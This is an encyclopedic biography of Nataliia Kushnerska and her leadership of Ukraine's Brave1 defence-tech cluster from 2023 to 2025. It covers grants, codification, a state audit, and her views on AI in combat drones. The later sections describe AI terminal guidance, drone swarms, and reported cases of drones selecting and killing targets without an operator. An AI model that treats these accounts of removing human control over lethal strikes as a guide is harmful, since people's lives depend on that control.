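# Nataliia Kushnerska: the career of the first head of Ukraine's Brave1 defence-tech cluster

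## Before Brave1, and the appointment in 2023

Nataliia Kushnerska (Наталія Кушнерська, also written Natalia; "Kushnerenko" is a mistake) is a Ukrainian manager who ran Brave1, the government's platform for new military technology, from its launch on 26 April 2023 until June 2025. Brave1 gives companies and inventors grants, help with testing and contacts with the armed forces. Before 2023 she managed an event agency. After Brave1 she became chief operating officer of Roboneers, a Ukrainian maker of military robots.

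The post mattered because many of Ukraine's new weapons were coming from private firms that had no settled way of dealing with the state. The head of Brave1 acted as an intermediary between these firms and the officials, soldiers and investors they depended on. At the launch, Kushnerska said the war had drawn hundreds of companies into defence technology, Ukraine Business News reported in *Ukraine has launched the BRAVE1 cluster for the development of defense technologies*. Two years later, Brave1 said it had more than 1,500 members.

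### Why the government set up Brave1

Kushnerska told Howe (2025), in *Ukraine's Brave1 highlights progress, invites collaboration*, that the Ukrainian defence-tech market had grown "practically from zero" since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. That is slightly overstated, since Roboneers dates from 2014, but the market certainly grew fast. The day after Brave1's launch, Ukrinform published an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, as *In a few years, defense technology companies worth more than a billion* (2023). He counted more than 80 companies in drones alone that would work with Brave1.

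Many of these firms lacked a route from a working product to a state contract. For *Ukraine launches BRAVE1 cluster for the defense technologies development* (2023), AIN.Capital asked startups that had just joined Brave1 what they wanted from it. They complained that customs delayed the components they needed, many of which have both civilian and military uses. Drone makers who already worked with the military could not figure out how to get permits to make munitions for their own drones. Because the state was the main customer, firms wanted grants, often just to build a first usable version. Small teams found it hard to deal directly with the Ministry of Defence over certification.

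Deloitte's *How to strengthen Ukrainian military and defense industry* describes even large Ukrainian companies that had developed a product at their own expense, tested it on the battlefield and won soldiers' interest, but could not work out how to get the military to adopt it. The Ministry of Defence, the General Staff, the state arms group Ukroboronprom and the units willing to try out weapons were separate and sometimes very distant from one another, and the approval procedures were opaque.

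Low profit limits also help to explain why so few small makers had bothered with state orders. Fedorov told Ukrinform that the old rules had limited a manufacturer's profit on foreign components to 1%, which pushed firms to move abroad or manipulate their paperwork. Oleksii Reznikov, the defence minister at the time, gave the old limit for drone contracts as 3%. Under either limit, a firm that assembled drones largely from imported parts earned very little from selling them to the state. The government raised the limit to 25% through a separate resolution, not through Brave1.

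Brave1 offered a single entry point. Developers, whether companies or individuals with an idea, registered on its website and described their projects. Experts assessed each project and decided whether to award a grant. Officials and officers from the founding bodies could also look through the projects, pick out the important ones and help test them. Investors could get access after a compliance check. Fedorov told reporters that, until then, entrepreneurs with money to invest had been phoning everyone they knew (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukraine launches platform for development of innovations in defense sector*).

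If a product proved itself, the Ministry of Defence took over. Reznikov said that his ministry wanted "mature developments" and would lead them "through all the labyrinths" to codification, the formal registration under a NATO-style stock number that lets the Ukrainian military buy and use a product. A volunteer group could give a drone directly to a unit it knew, but regular state purchases required codification. Few projects get that far. Digital State UA's *Brave1*, an official summary, lists more than 3,500 registered developments and more than 260 codified to NATO standards. The comparison is rough because the larger number includes early ideas as well as finished products.

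Fedorov said Brave1 would focus at first on drones, satellite communications, electronic systems and electronic warfare. Electronic warfare means jamming or disrupting radio and navigation signals, and both armies in Ukraine use it mainly against drones. AIN.Capital's list of priorities was longer and included robots, which in this war mostly means ground robots, uncrewed land vehicles that carry supplies or weapons, evacuate wounded soldiers, or lay or clear mines. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation later praised Kushnerska's time in charge, it singled out the markets for ground robots and electronic warfare equipment, which it said Ukraine had "fully launched" in those years, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the new director*.

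### Fedorov's ministry and the five other founders

Six state bodies founded Brave1, according to the Ministry of Economy's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023): the Ministry of Economy itself, the Ministry of Defence, the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the Ministry of Strategic Industries, the General Staff of the Armed Forces, and the National Security and Defence Council, which coordinates security policy under the president. Their representatives signed a memorandum at the launch in Kyiv. The National Security and Defence Council's *Serhiy Demedyuk* (2023) notes that the Innovation Development Fund also signed. The fund belonged to the Ministry of Digital Transformation, so Fedorov's side had two signatures on the document.

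Fedorov's ministry had a larger role than the other five partners. The idea was the ministry's, and Odessa Journal's *Defense-tech cluster Brave1* describes the others as joining at its initiative. The ministry also provided the institution on which Brave1 was built. On the eve of the launch, Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Launch BRAVE1 Cluster for Defense Tech Development* identified this as the Innovation Development Fund, while Interfax-Ukraine named the Ukrainian Startup Fund. The ministry has since described the Innovation Development Fund as uniting the Ukrainian Startup Fund and Brave1, so the two reports probably refer to the same office.

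Through the fund, the ministry controlled the grants. Fedorov told Ukrinform that Brave1's projects had an initial budget of 50 million hryvnias, and told Interfax-Ukraine that the fund had more than 100 million for grants altogether. The ministry was considering awards of $5,000, $25,000, $50,000 and $75,000, depending on the project. The other founders contributed what the ministry lacked. The General Staff and the Ministry of Defence could set developers specific tasks, and the Ministry of Economy promised help with patents and finding investors.

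Fedorov told Ukrinform that he wanted to turn the government into a venture investor. The state would create the environment and pay for early work, but leave the rest to private accelerators and funds, which he thought were better at it. One of his deputies, Oleksandr (Alex) Bornyakov, was also involved in the project. The Record interviewed him about Brave1 soon after the launch and credited him with helping to turn Ukraine's IT industry into a defence industry.

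According to Emerging Europe's *Ukraine's push to become a global defence tech leader*, Fedorov said that work on Brave1 began before the full-scale invasion and intensified greatly in the six or seven months before the launch, and he announced the coming cluster at a meeting in Warsaw on 31 March 2023. Kushnerska joined in early 2023, when that push was well under way. It is fair to credit Fedorov and his ministry with conceiving the cluster, and Kushnerska with building up the organisation.

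Brave1 stayed under the same ministry after the launch team and the minister had changed. In 2026 its chief executive, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, said in dev.ua's *Sooner or later it will happen* that it would eventually move to the Ministry of Defence.

### The earlier career

Almost everything public about Kushnerska's career before 2023 comes from one short speaker biography, UTomorrow's *Nataliia Kushnerska*, written after the launch of Brave1. According to the biography, she was general manager of Diplomat Service, an event agency, for 15 years and led more than 50 projects in Ukraine and abroad. She had also advised the First Deputy Minister of Economy.

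Neither that biography nor a later one, IT Arena's *Natalia Kushnerska*, gives dates for these posts, names the first deputy minister or mentions any education. The wording also doesn't make clear whether she advised the ministry while running the agency or after leaving it. The first deputy minister held a different office from the two Ministry of Economy officials who spoke for Brave1 in April 2023, the minister Yuliia Svyrydenko and the deputy minister Ihor Fomenko.

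Speakers or their staff usually write such biographies, so the figure of 50 projects is probably Kushnerska's own count. There is no particular reason to doubt the outline, since someone trying to impress a defence audience would be unlikely to invent 15 years in event management.

### Chief operations officer, head or chief executive

Sources differ on which post Kushnerska took up in 2023. Ukraine Business News called her the head of Brave1 in its report of the launch. That same year, UTomorrow called her chief operations officer and said she had started the job in early 2023, before Brave1 officially opened. Two years later, when the ministry announced her appointment as director of the Innovation Development Fund, it said she had become "the head of Brave1" in April 2023.

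The best evidence that Kushnerska's title changed is *AOC Gold Medal Award* (Bamford, 2025), Erik Bamford's April 2025 nomination of her for a medal of the Association of Old Crows, an international society for electronic warfare specialists. Bamford, who led an electronic warfare branch in the Norwegian Armed Forces, had no stake in which title she held. He recalled a talk she gave to the society in May 2024, "then as the COO of Brave1", and entered her current title as chief executive officer. dev.ua's *This year, they want to attract $100 million to Ukrainian defense tech* (2025), a report from a forum early that year, also calls her the CEO. The change therefore happened between May 2024 and the first months of 2025.

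If Kushnerska was chief operations officer until then, somebody else may have been chief executive. One hint of this is a link to another story on the page of dev.ua's *Brave1 and the Ukrainian Startup Fund united under "one roof"*, which mentions a "former BRAVE1 CEO" who was to head an Estonian defence company's anti-drone plant in Ukraine. That cannot be Kushnerska, who went to a Ukrainian firm. It may be Sergiy Koshman. Vialko reported in *Estonian company to produce missile systems in Ukraine* (2024) that the Estonian company Frankenburg Technologies had appointed Koshman as its chief executive in Ukraine. The country, the product and the job match, but Vialko lists his earlier work at the Ukrainian president's office and at Nokia Siemens Networks and does not mention Brave1, so the identification is a guess.

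Journalists and conference organisers have used these titles loosely, so a single source's title for someone is weak evidence of the post they held. In spring 2025 Brave1's own site called Kushnerska "Director". Ukrinform used both "head" and "Director" in one article, *ShaBlia turrets, Rys platforms, Liut combat robot*, and "CEO" in another. Defence iQ's *Nataliia Kushnerska*, in the programme of a June 2025 conference, still listed her as COO, probably from an old biography. In August 2026 the television channel 24 Канал ran an interview with a successor, Iryna Zabolotna, *Ми вже думаємо про наше майбутнє і про закінчення війни* (2026). Its headline calls her the director of Brave1, but the text gives her post as operations director. Hrytsenyuk was chief executive that year, so Brave1 by then had both a chief executive and an operations director.

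Kushnerska most likely joined as chief operations officer in early 2023, acted publicly as the cluster's head from the day of the launch, and received the title of chief executive in 2024 or early 2025. The ministry's use of "head" in its statement fits this, since the word describes a role and need not be a formal title. It is unclear who had formal authority over Brave1 on 26 April 2023. The launch announcements from the Ministry of Economy and the National Security and Defence Council name ministers, deputies and signatories, but no head of the cluster. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's own text, reproduced in DIA's *Ukraine launches BRAVE1 defence tech cluster to stimulate development of military innovations*, does not name one either. Brave1 was then a project that relied on a state fund, and someone may well have been doing the job of head before the post formally existed. The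 first of Kushnerska's posts with a plain official announcement is her directorship of the fund, in early 2025.

### From events to defence technology

Nobody involved has publicly explained why the ministry chose an event manager or said whether it considered anyone else. The reasons below are inferred from the job itself.

UTomorrow describes that job as responsibility for cooperation with government institutions, enterprises, developers, funds and startups. The founders announced five areas of work, including uniting everyone in the industry on a single platform, and showing new products to the armed forces and collecting their opinions. Fedorov planned conferences at which developers would pitch to military officials, and his ministry was already running defence hackathons. The job required bringing together six government bodies, several hundred companies and many officers, and 15 years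 of organising events is reasonable preparation for that.

Experts assessed the applications, and the Ministry of Defence decided what to take into service, so the head of Brave1 did not have to judge the weapons. If Kushnerska lacked engineering training, that would have mattered less in this job than in a laboratory or a factory.

This argument is limited because much of what the startups had asked for in 2023 was administrative (permits, customs clearance, certification), and an events career teaches little about that. Kushnerska's time as an adviser is more relevant, particularly because the Ministry of Economy was one of Brave1's six founders, but without dates it is unclear whether she still knew anyone there when Brave1 began.

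Bamford comes nearest to an outside view of how the liaison work mattered. He credited Brave1 under Kushnerska with changing how the armed forces put their requirements to industry, and called the cluster a bridge between the two that set time and cost limits for new electronic warfare equipment. He was nominating her for a medal, so he was arguing in her favour, and he wrote about her results rather than her past. But he praised her handling of relations between soldiers and manufacturers, the part of the job closest to her earlier work.

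## Running Brave1, 2023 to 2025

### From registration to a contract

In April 2025, two months before leaving, Kushnerska explained how a product moved through Brave1 in the Ukrinform interview *Lots of countries are currently reviewing their own weapons systems* (2025). Brave1 first checked that the team applying had no ties to Russia. Military experts then examined and scored its product. If the product passed, the team became a member and could apply for a grant. A separate group of experts assessed the grant application, and the supervisory board of the Innovation Development Fund made the decision. Kushnerska told Howe that the independent experts included scientists, soldiers, business analysts and founders of successful startups.

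Ukraine's state audit body, the Accounting Chamber, found in *Development of Innovations and Technologies for Defence Needs under Martial Law* (2025) that the rules let the board disregard the scores and refuse a project without giving reasons. In 2024 the programme received 649 applications and the board still approved 337, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's report on that year's budget, *Звіт про виконання паспорта бюджетної програми на 2024 рік*.

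A grant typically helped a team build and test a prototype. Soldiers tried robots in realistic missions at a proving ground. If a robot did well, they tested it in combat and told its makers what to change. Brave1 then helped with codification by supplying templates for the design documents that state examiners wanted. Finally, it gave the Ministry of Defence and the Defence Procurement Agency a database of makers whose codified products had passed field trials. The ministry signed the contracts. Brave1 did not buy weapons itself, so a product could pass every stage without getting an order.

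### From small grants to commissioned products

At first Brave1 tried to help everyone who came. The earliest grants were $5,000, too little to develop a weapon, but Kushnerska said many teams took the money as a sign that the government needed them. "We just went and kicked down the door that was closed to businesses," she told Ukrinform. The fund backed only 52 projects in 2023, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's evaluation of the same budget programme, *Результати оцінки ефективності бюджетної програми за 2024 рік*. Grants later grew, and in September 2024 the drone startup Frontline received $48,450 to develop its Linza bomber, according to Vestbee's *Kyiv-based drone startup Frontline receives over $48k grant funding from BRAVE1* (2024).

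In the second phase, the armed forces said what they needed and Brave1 looked for firms to make it. Kushnerska's examples were Ukrainian equivalents of the Chinese Mavic reconnaissance drone, interceptor drones, and drones with terminal guidance. Terminal guidance is software that keeps a drone on its target during the last part of the flight, even under jamming. Howe dates the interceptor competition to April 2024 and reports that three Ukrainian developers produced four upgraded versions of the Mavic.

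A government resolution of March 2024 set formal rules for such competitions. Under these rules, an authorised state body sent a written request, and the fund then invited developers to compete. Two requests arrived that year, in May and September, and the supervisory board moved money out of the ordinary grant programme to pay for them. Only one competition was held under these rules in 2024, and it drew six entries and led to three contracts.

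Between January 2024 and June 2025, the Accounting Chamber found, the fund signed 10 competition contracts worth 2,246.6 million hryvnias and financed 437 ordinary grants worth 745 million. The contracts averaged about 225 million hryvnias each (more than $5 million), and the grants 1.7 million (about $41,000). Brave1 was still open to small teams at the end of Kushnerska's time, but three-quarters of this money went to competition contracts for products that the state had requested.

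Kushnerska acknowledged that Russia had moved first on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, but said Ukrainian firms were working intensively on their own. In spring 2025 Brave1 restarted its ordinary grants, offering 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (roughly $12,000 to $190,000).

### Ground robots and trench jammers

Brave1 concentrated first on ground robots, and they are the strongest evidence in its favour. Kushnerska said that Ukraine had not codified any before the cluster opened, though some makers already existed. By April 2024 developers had registered more than 200, according to Brave1's anniversary summary, *Brave1: A Year of Uniting Ukrainian Tech Powerhouse for Defense* (2024). Around the start of 2025, Kushnerska wrote in the Kyiv Independent's *What to expect from Ukraine's defense innovation in 2025* that Brave1 had examined more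 than 300 and that more than 40 had been codified.

The English text of her April interview raises this to "more than five dozen", probably a mistranslation of "five tens". It also gives five dozen codified electronic warfare products and seven dozen companies with new investment, where Ukrinform's shorter article gives 50 and 70, so more than 50 is the safer figure for ground robots too. The robots included the Rys platform, the ShaBlya gun turret that can be mounted on it, and the TerMIT, which carries supplies and evacuates the wounded.

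Grants probably contributed a good deal to this. Of the 289 contracts the fund signed in 2024, 66 were for ground and maritime robots, almost as many as the 68 for aerial drones, although the aerial drone industry was much larger.

Trench jammers, small devices that protect a position by disrupting the signals of approaching drones, developed differently. In her Kyiv Independent article, Kushnerska counted more than 140 Ukrainian makers of electronic warfare equipment and over 30 codified products, a figure that had passed 50 by April. Yet only 14 of the 2024 contracts went to electronic warfare, a category that also covered cyberwarfare and counter-intelligence. Changes in the law and help with testing and paperwork probably mattered more to these firms than grants did. dev.ua's *Top managers are being replaced at the Innovation Development Fund* reported that when the ministry later appointed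 Viktor Rudenko to run the fund, it credited rules he had worked on since 2022 with stimulating the markets for drones, electronic warfare equipment and ammunition. The ministry had earlier credited the electronic warfare market to Brave1 under Kushnerska.

Most of the jammers were also fairly simple. According to Kushnerska, they had a short range and flooded a frequency with noise, and more powerful and selective systems were still in development.

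### Limited budgets and rigid contracts

The main problem Kushnerska named in April 2025 was that many companies could make more than the state could afford to buy. She also thought the contracts were too rigid. Codification and delivery often took so long that a product needed an update before it reached the soldiers. She wanted contracts that gave manufacturers some certainty but let both sides change the specifications during the work.

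Brave1 could not fix either problem alone, because the Ministry of Defence signed the contracts. It could add codified products to the list, but unless the budget grew as fast as the list, more of them would go without orders.

Brigades also had their own money, which they used to buy many different models. Kushnerska defended this "zoo of technologies" on the grounds that soldiers should choose what worked for them rather than fight with whatever they were offered. This is a reasonable answer for a brigade commander, but so much variety makes training, repairs and spare parts harder to organise, and she did not discuss that problem. Brave1 did plan an online marketplace where units could buy anything from ground robots to drone components. Resilience Media reported the hope that a single catalogue would help units keep up with new products and stop buying ones that no longer worked.

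### Products, grants and state money

Almost all the figures on Brave1's growth, including those in Bamford's medal nomination, come from Brave1 or the ministry, though they are consistent with one another. Odessa Journal's *The Ukrainian defense innovation industry* quotes the total Brave1 reported about 18 months after the launch, and dev.ua gives the ministry's figures from June 2025.

| Date | Registered products | Codified products | Source |
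|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | over 1,600 | 60 | dev.ua |
| Autumn 2024 | over 3,000 | not given | Odessa Journal |
| End of 2024 | over 3,200 | over 230 | Bamford |
| April 2025 | over 3,500 | not given | Ukrinform |
| June 2025 | over 3,600 | 300 | dev.ua |

Registrations nearly doubled in about six months and then slowed. The number of codified products almost quadrupled by the end of 2024. Some of these were probably already finished and waiting for paperwork, so the increase shows that more weapons were getting through codification, but not that Brave1 had created them all.

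When Ukrinform asked what share of the technology at the front came from Brave1's members, Kushnerska instead estimated the share of companies that had joined. She said that about 90% of the makers of drones and ground robots were members, and that "perhaps at least 80 percent" of all defence-tech companies had registered, but added that this was hard to estimate. Ukrinform's news article misreported this as 80% of the defence technology in use at the front, which became the best-known claim about Brave1's reach. The introduction to the interview makes a similar claim. The share of companies registered does not establish the share of technology in use, because a registered company may have nothing at the front, while one large manufacturer may supply thousands of drones.

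Kushnerska put the total at more than 500 grants worth over 2.2 billion hryvnias, a little over $50 million. The ministry's figure in June was $50 million, up from $3 million a year earlier. The number of grants roughly matches the 52 projects of 2023 plus the 447 contracts that the auditors counted for the next 18 months. The average of about 4.4 million hryvnias per grant is misleading, because a few competition winners received most of the money.

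State funding rose from 1.5 billion hryvnias in 2024 to 2.9 billion in 2025. Kushnerska said 650 million of the 2025 sum was for ordinary grants and over 2 billion for competitions. The ministry reported that it had used the 2024 sum in full, but in the accounts this means it had paid the money into the fund's capital. Developers had not necessarily received all of it.

### Private investment

At a forum in Kyiv in February 2025, Kushnerska told Militarnyi that investment in Ukrainian defence technology had risen from $8 million in 2023 to $40 million in 2024, and that the plan for 2025 was $100 million. She gave the same figures to Ukrinform. The rise from 2023 to 2024 was fivefold, but she called it eightfold in her Kyiv Independent article.

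The article may have used an older figure for 2023. In autumn 2024 Brave1 put investment for the year so far at more than $25 million, and dev.ua reported in a headline that foreign investment in the first three quarters was five times the total for 2023. These figures suggest a 2023 total of about $5 million, and $40 million is eight times that. This is a guess, because dev.ua's comparison covered only foreign investment in 2024, but it would explain the discrepancy without an arithmetic error.

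More than 70 companies shared the $40 million, an average of less than $600,000 each. Kushnerska told Howe that a typical first round was $300,000 to $500,000. Most of the investors were individuals, but foreign venture funds also invested. According to Odessa Journal's *The most foreign investors are interested in software for Defense Tech*, foreign investors preferred software because a company could sell it to other manufacturers as well as to the government. They also liked components such as cameras and motors, which have civilian uses and so face fewer investment restrictions. Because military exports were banned, companies that could sell only finished weapons depended mainly on the government.

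Defence startups reached the target, raising over $105 million in 2025, according to dev.ua's *Does the Accounting Chamber have any complaints against the Ministry*. Kushnerska had left Brave1 halfway through that year. How much credit Brave1 deserves is less clear, because the totals seem to cover the whole Ukrainian sector and nobody has published a breakdown separating the deals Brave1 arranged from those that would have happened anyway.

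### Director of the Innovation Development Fund

In early 2025 the ministry promoted Kushnerska to director of the Innovation Development Fund. The job made her responsible for attracting investment to civilian as well as military startups, and for getting new technology to the front faster. The civilian side was the Ukrainian Startup Fund. Since 2023 it had issued 45 grants worth over $1.5 million with foreign donors' help, and more than 250 grants worth over €10 million through the Seeds of Bravery programme.

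dev.ua later described the fund as newly created by a merger of Brave1 and the Ukrainian Startup Fund. The fund was in fact older, since it had signed Brave1's founding memorandum. The ministry's budget papers record orders of December 2023 and April 2024 that increased its capital, and in May 2024 it issued the rules of the Brave1 grant programme. The ministry seems to have put two existing operations under one director without founding a new institution.

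The Accounting Chamber found that no law or regulation defined Brave1, and officials used the name for a platform, a website, a cluster and a grant programme. The fund held the money and signed the grant contracts. As its director, Kushnerska had formal responsibility for both for the first time, though the supervisory board still chose the projects. She held the post for only a few months.

### A medal nomination and a state audit

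Bamford nominated Kushnerska for the Association of Old Crows' Gold Medal on 22 April 2025. He praised her work between soldiers and industry, and argued that Brave1 had helped shift European thinking from a few large, expensive weapons towards cheap ones that firms could make quickly and close to the battlefield. This is useful as a Norwegian officer's view of Brave1's influence abroad, but he gave no example of a policy that had changed. He also credited Brave1 with producing military capabilities worth more than $40 million. Brave1 produced no weapons, and the sum looks like the private investment total for 2024.

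On 7 August 2025, JED's *AOC Announces 2025 Prestige Award Winners* (2025) named Dave Hime, not Kushnerska, as the recipient, for work on adaptive electronic warfare systems.

The Accounting Chamber's audit is much stronger evidence. It covers January 2024 to June 2025, most of Kushnerska's time at Brave1, and the auditors had access to the fund's documents. They found "real practical achievements", with soldiers using some of the funded drones, ground robots, secure radios and mobile jammers in combat.

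They also found that the fund had only partly met its 2024 targets, reaching between 25% and 85% of each. These percentages match the ministry's own report, which shows that the fund held one of four planned competitions and signed 289 of 564 planned contracts. The ministry blamed the late arrival of the competition rules, the larger size of competition grants, and a cyberattack on 19 December 2024 that shut down state registers and held up 49 contracts. The cyberattack explains little, since even with those 49 the fund would have reached only 60% of its contract target. The deliberate shift towards a few large competition grants is a better explanation.

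A more serious finding was that the fund could not properly measure whether its grants worked. It lacked suitable targets, and recipients did not have to report fully on whether soldiers ever used their products. By late February 2025 the fund had signed 329 contracts worth 507 million hryvnias under rules that did not yet define the programme's aims and priorities. Some projects did fail. In dev.ua's *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, Andriy Hrytsenyuk, who took over Brave1 in mid-2025, discussed how often companies it funded never released the product they had promised.

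ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reported that Fedorov presented the audit as proof that the grants were effective. The findings don't go that far, but Hennadiy Plis, the auditor responsible, was also fairly positive. He told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that recipients had held 359 million hryvnias of grant money for long periods, but also that the fund's way of distributing money could be an example to other state institutions.

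It is hard to say how much of the criticism applies to Kushnerska personally. She led Brave1 throughout the audited period but directed the fund only from early 2025, and the ministry was responsible for the budget targets. By May 2026 the fund had carried out seven of the auditors' eight recommendations, according to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up. The supervisory board must now record its reasons when it rejects a higher-scoring project in a competition, and the fund must monitor products after their grants end.

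## What Kushnerska has said about AI in drones

Kushnerska's case for AI in drones starts from the fact that Ukraine has fewer soldiers to draw on than Russia. In April 2025 she told Ukrinform that Brave1's central motivation was therefore "to make robots fight in place of humans". She had already explained AI's role in two articles around the start of that year, the Atlantic Council's *Missiles, AI, and drone swarms* and her Kyiv Independent piece, and then in a February interview with Forbes Ukraine.

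Others made the same argument. She opened Brave1's forum in Kyiv that February, where Colonel Andrii Lebedenko, a deputy to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said the commander's objective was to replace frontline personnel with every available technology, according to Resilience Media's *Dispatches from Brave1's Defence Tech Innovations Forum in Kyiv* (2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Many of the Ukrainians shared this goal, though nobody had turned it into a written strategy.

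CSIS reports that in December 2024, dozens of ground robots and drones attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without any infantry. People steered the machines by remote control, so the attack kept soldiers out of the line of fire but did not necessarily require fewer people. AI could reduce the number needed if it took over some of the operators' work.

### From terminal guidance to swarms

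Kushnerska described terminal guidance as the main advance of 2024. Without it, the pilot steers a small attack drone all the way to the target using live video from the drone's camera. If jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the drone usually misses. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and the software stores an image of it, follows it in the video and steers towards it, even if the link fails or the target moves.

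Simple targeting systems follow a patch of pixels and can drift off the target as the drone gets closer. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the drone software company the Fourth Law, said his product instead recognised a particular vehicle and tracked its outline. The product added about $70 to the cost of a drone. Azhnyuk called this kind of targeting the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot.

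Kushnerska wrote for the Atlantic Council that the next stage was drones that used AI "throughout their flight" and not only at the end. She did not say which tasks the AI would do. It could navigate without satellite signals, for example by comparing camera images with a stored map, and it could also search for targets on the way. If the drone only finds its own way to a place that someone has chosen, a person still decides what to attack, but that may no longer be true if it also picks the target.

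The third step was swarms, groups of drones that share out targets and avoid collisions by coordinating with one another under a single operator. In both articles, and again to Forbes Ukraine, Kushnerska described this as a move beyond the rule of "one drone, one operator". Of the steps, this one follows most directly from the shortage of people, since each operator could do the work of several.

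### Two hundred AI projects, five early swarms

In February 2025 Kushnerska told Forbes Ukraine that Brave1 was working on five swarm MVPs (minimum viable products, or versions just complete enough to try out), according to dev.ua's *It's a hot technology*. In April she named swarms among Brave1's funding priorities.

She also wrote that Brave1 was supporting over 200 AI projects, a figure that was probably out of date. Brave1's press service had given the same number for UNN's *Approximately every eighth development on the Brave1 platform uses AI* in spring 2024, when the platform had just over 1,600 registered products. By the time of Kushnerska's article, that total had roughly doubled, and the number of AI projects had presumably grown too. The 200 projects were not all drones. Her examples of military AI included Delta and Griselda, which help analyse intelligence.

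The Kyiv Independent later wrote that she had claimed over 200 AI developments "on the battlefield" as of February 2025. This is very probably wrong, though the mistake could be hers or the newspaper's. In April 2026 the Defence Ministry counted more than 300 AI developments registered with Brave1 but only a little over 70 AI and computer-vision systems in active use, as Myronyshena reported in *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*.

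Kushnerska told Forbes Ukraine that the missile programme, rather than swarms, might change the war most in 2025, while aerial drones would "remain the base". Dozens of companies were working on missiles, though she would not give details. In the Atlantic Council article, she reasoned that Ukraine could use its own missiles against targets inside Russia when its partners were reluctant to authorise strikes with theirs. She named trench jammers as the game changer of 2023, and ground robots and drone ammunition as those of 2024. None of these depended mainly on AI, so she was less enthusiastic about AI than the phrase "hot technology" suggests.

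### How the expectations turned out

In June 2025, the month Kushnerska left Brave1, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side had used AI drones at scale. Both had some drones that could lock onto a target, but a person still had to tell them what to attack.

Even terminal guidance, the most mature of the three steps, had a mixed record. CSIS found that software that steers the drone, including on its final approach, raised the strike success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. But a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". According to the Institute for the Study of War, he said it usually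 worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but small quadcopters struggled with moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat.

The two accounts may describe different products, and CSIS relied partly on companies that sell this software. The manufacturer was developing the technology he criticised, which makes his complaints more believable. The high success rates probably hold for good equipment in suitable conditions, but not for the average drone at the front. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

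Meanwhile, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones as a simpler way to avoid jamming. Kushnerska does not mention them in either of her two articles, but in April she told Ukrinform that Ukrainian firms had extended the drones' range from 5 kilometres to more than 20.

Small swarms did reach combat. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* cites analysts who dated the first known routine use to 2024, with software from Swarmer, a startup that Brave1 supported. CSIS described swarming as limited to small experiments. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a swarm. CSIS meant drones that communicate, decide and adapt together, which nobody had yet built. According to dev.ua, a typical Swarmer mission used one reconnaissance drone and two attack drones, and needed three people instead of nine. Swarmer had tested 25 drones together and planned to try 100.

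Reducing the number of people from nine to three supports Kushnerska's argument about personnel, but it is still far from one person directing a large group.

There was also some progress on using AI throughout the flight. On 29 May 2025 Fedorov announced that Brave1 had created a "mother drone" and tested it in combat. He said it could carry two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was, because testing was still under way. In July Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine that full autonomy was the eventual goal but would probably take years, NV (2025) reported. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok, the head of the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, still thought full integration of AI across the battlefield might be several years off, according to AP (2026).

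Kushnerska was right about the direction of development, but 2025 was too early for most of it. She had named priorities without promising dates, except that she expected Ukrainian units to seek to use swarms more widely that year.

### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tried fully autonomous drones against soldiers around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters programmed to destroy everything they encountered flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russians. The drones reportedly cut their radio link and searched for targets with onboard software.

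The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it and probably won't. *Autonomous Lethal Drones*, a commentary by Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, also traces the disclosure to Kokhanovskyy. Kokhanovskyy may well know what happened, but he has a stake in the subject because he thinks Ukraine should loosen its rules on autonomous weapons and is building a battery of 64 largely autonomous interceptor drones.

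If he is right, the test took place about half a year before Kushnerska said developers were still working on AI throughout the flight. She could still be right, since a single trial does not mean developers had a working weapon. Neither Small Wars Journal article connects Brave1 with the test.

The other case is Russian, and the evidence for it is better. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flying at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined drone wreckage from this and several other attacks, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Inside the drone they found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition, and unencrypted object-recognition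 code, as Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

Ukraine's military and investigators confirm this case and have physical evidence, but Ukraine is a party to the war. The code shows that the drone could recognise certain objects, but does not by itself prove that no operator approved the attack. Ukrainian observers had described something similar a year earlier. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports from May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected targets without an operator's authorisation, in test groups of two to six.

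### Who decides to strike

Searches in English and Ukrainian found no statement by Kushnerska on who must decide to attack, what should happen when software misidentifies a target, or international rules for autonomous weapons. Her closest remarks describe technology, such as drones locking onto targets "identified by operators" and swarms "controlled by a single operator". Both descriptions put a person in charge, but neither includes a requirement that the person approve each strike. Ukrinform did not ask her about this.

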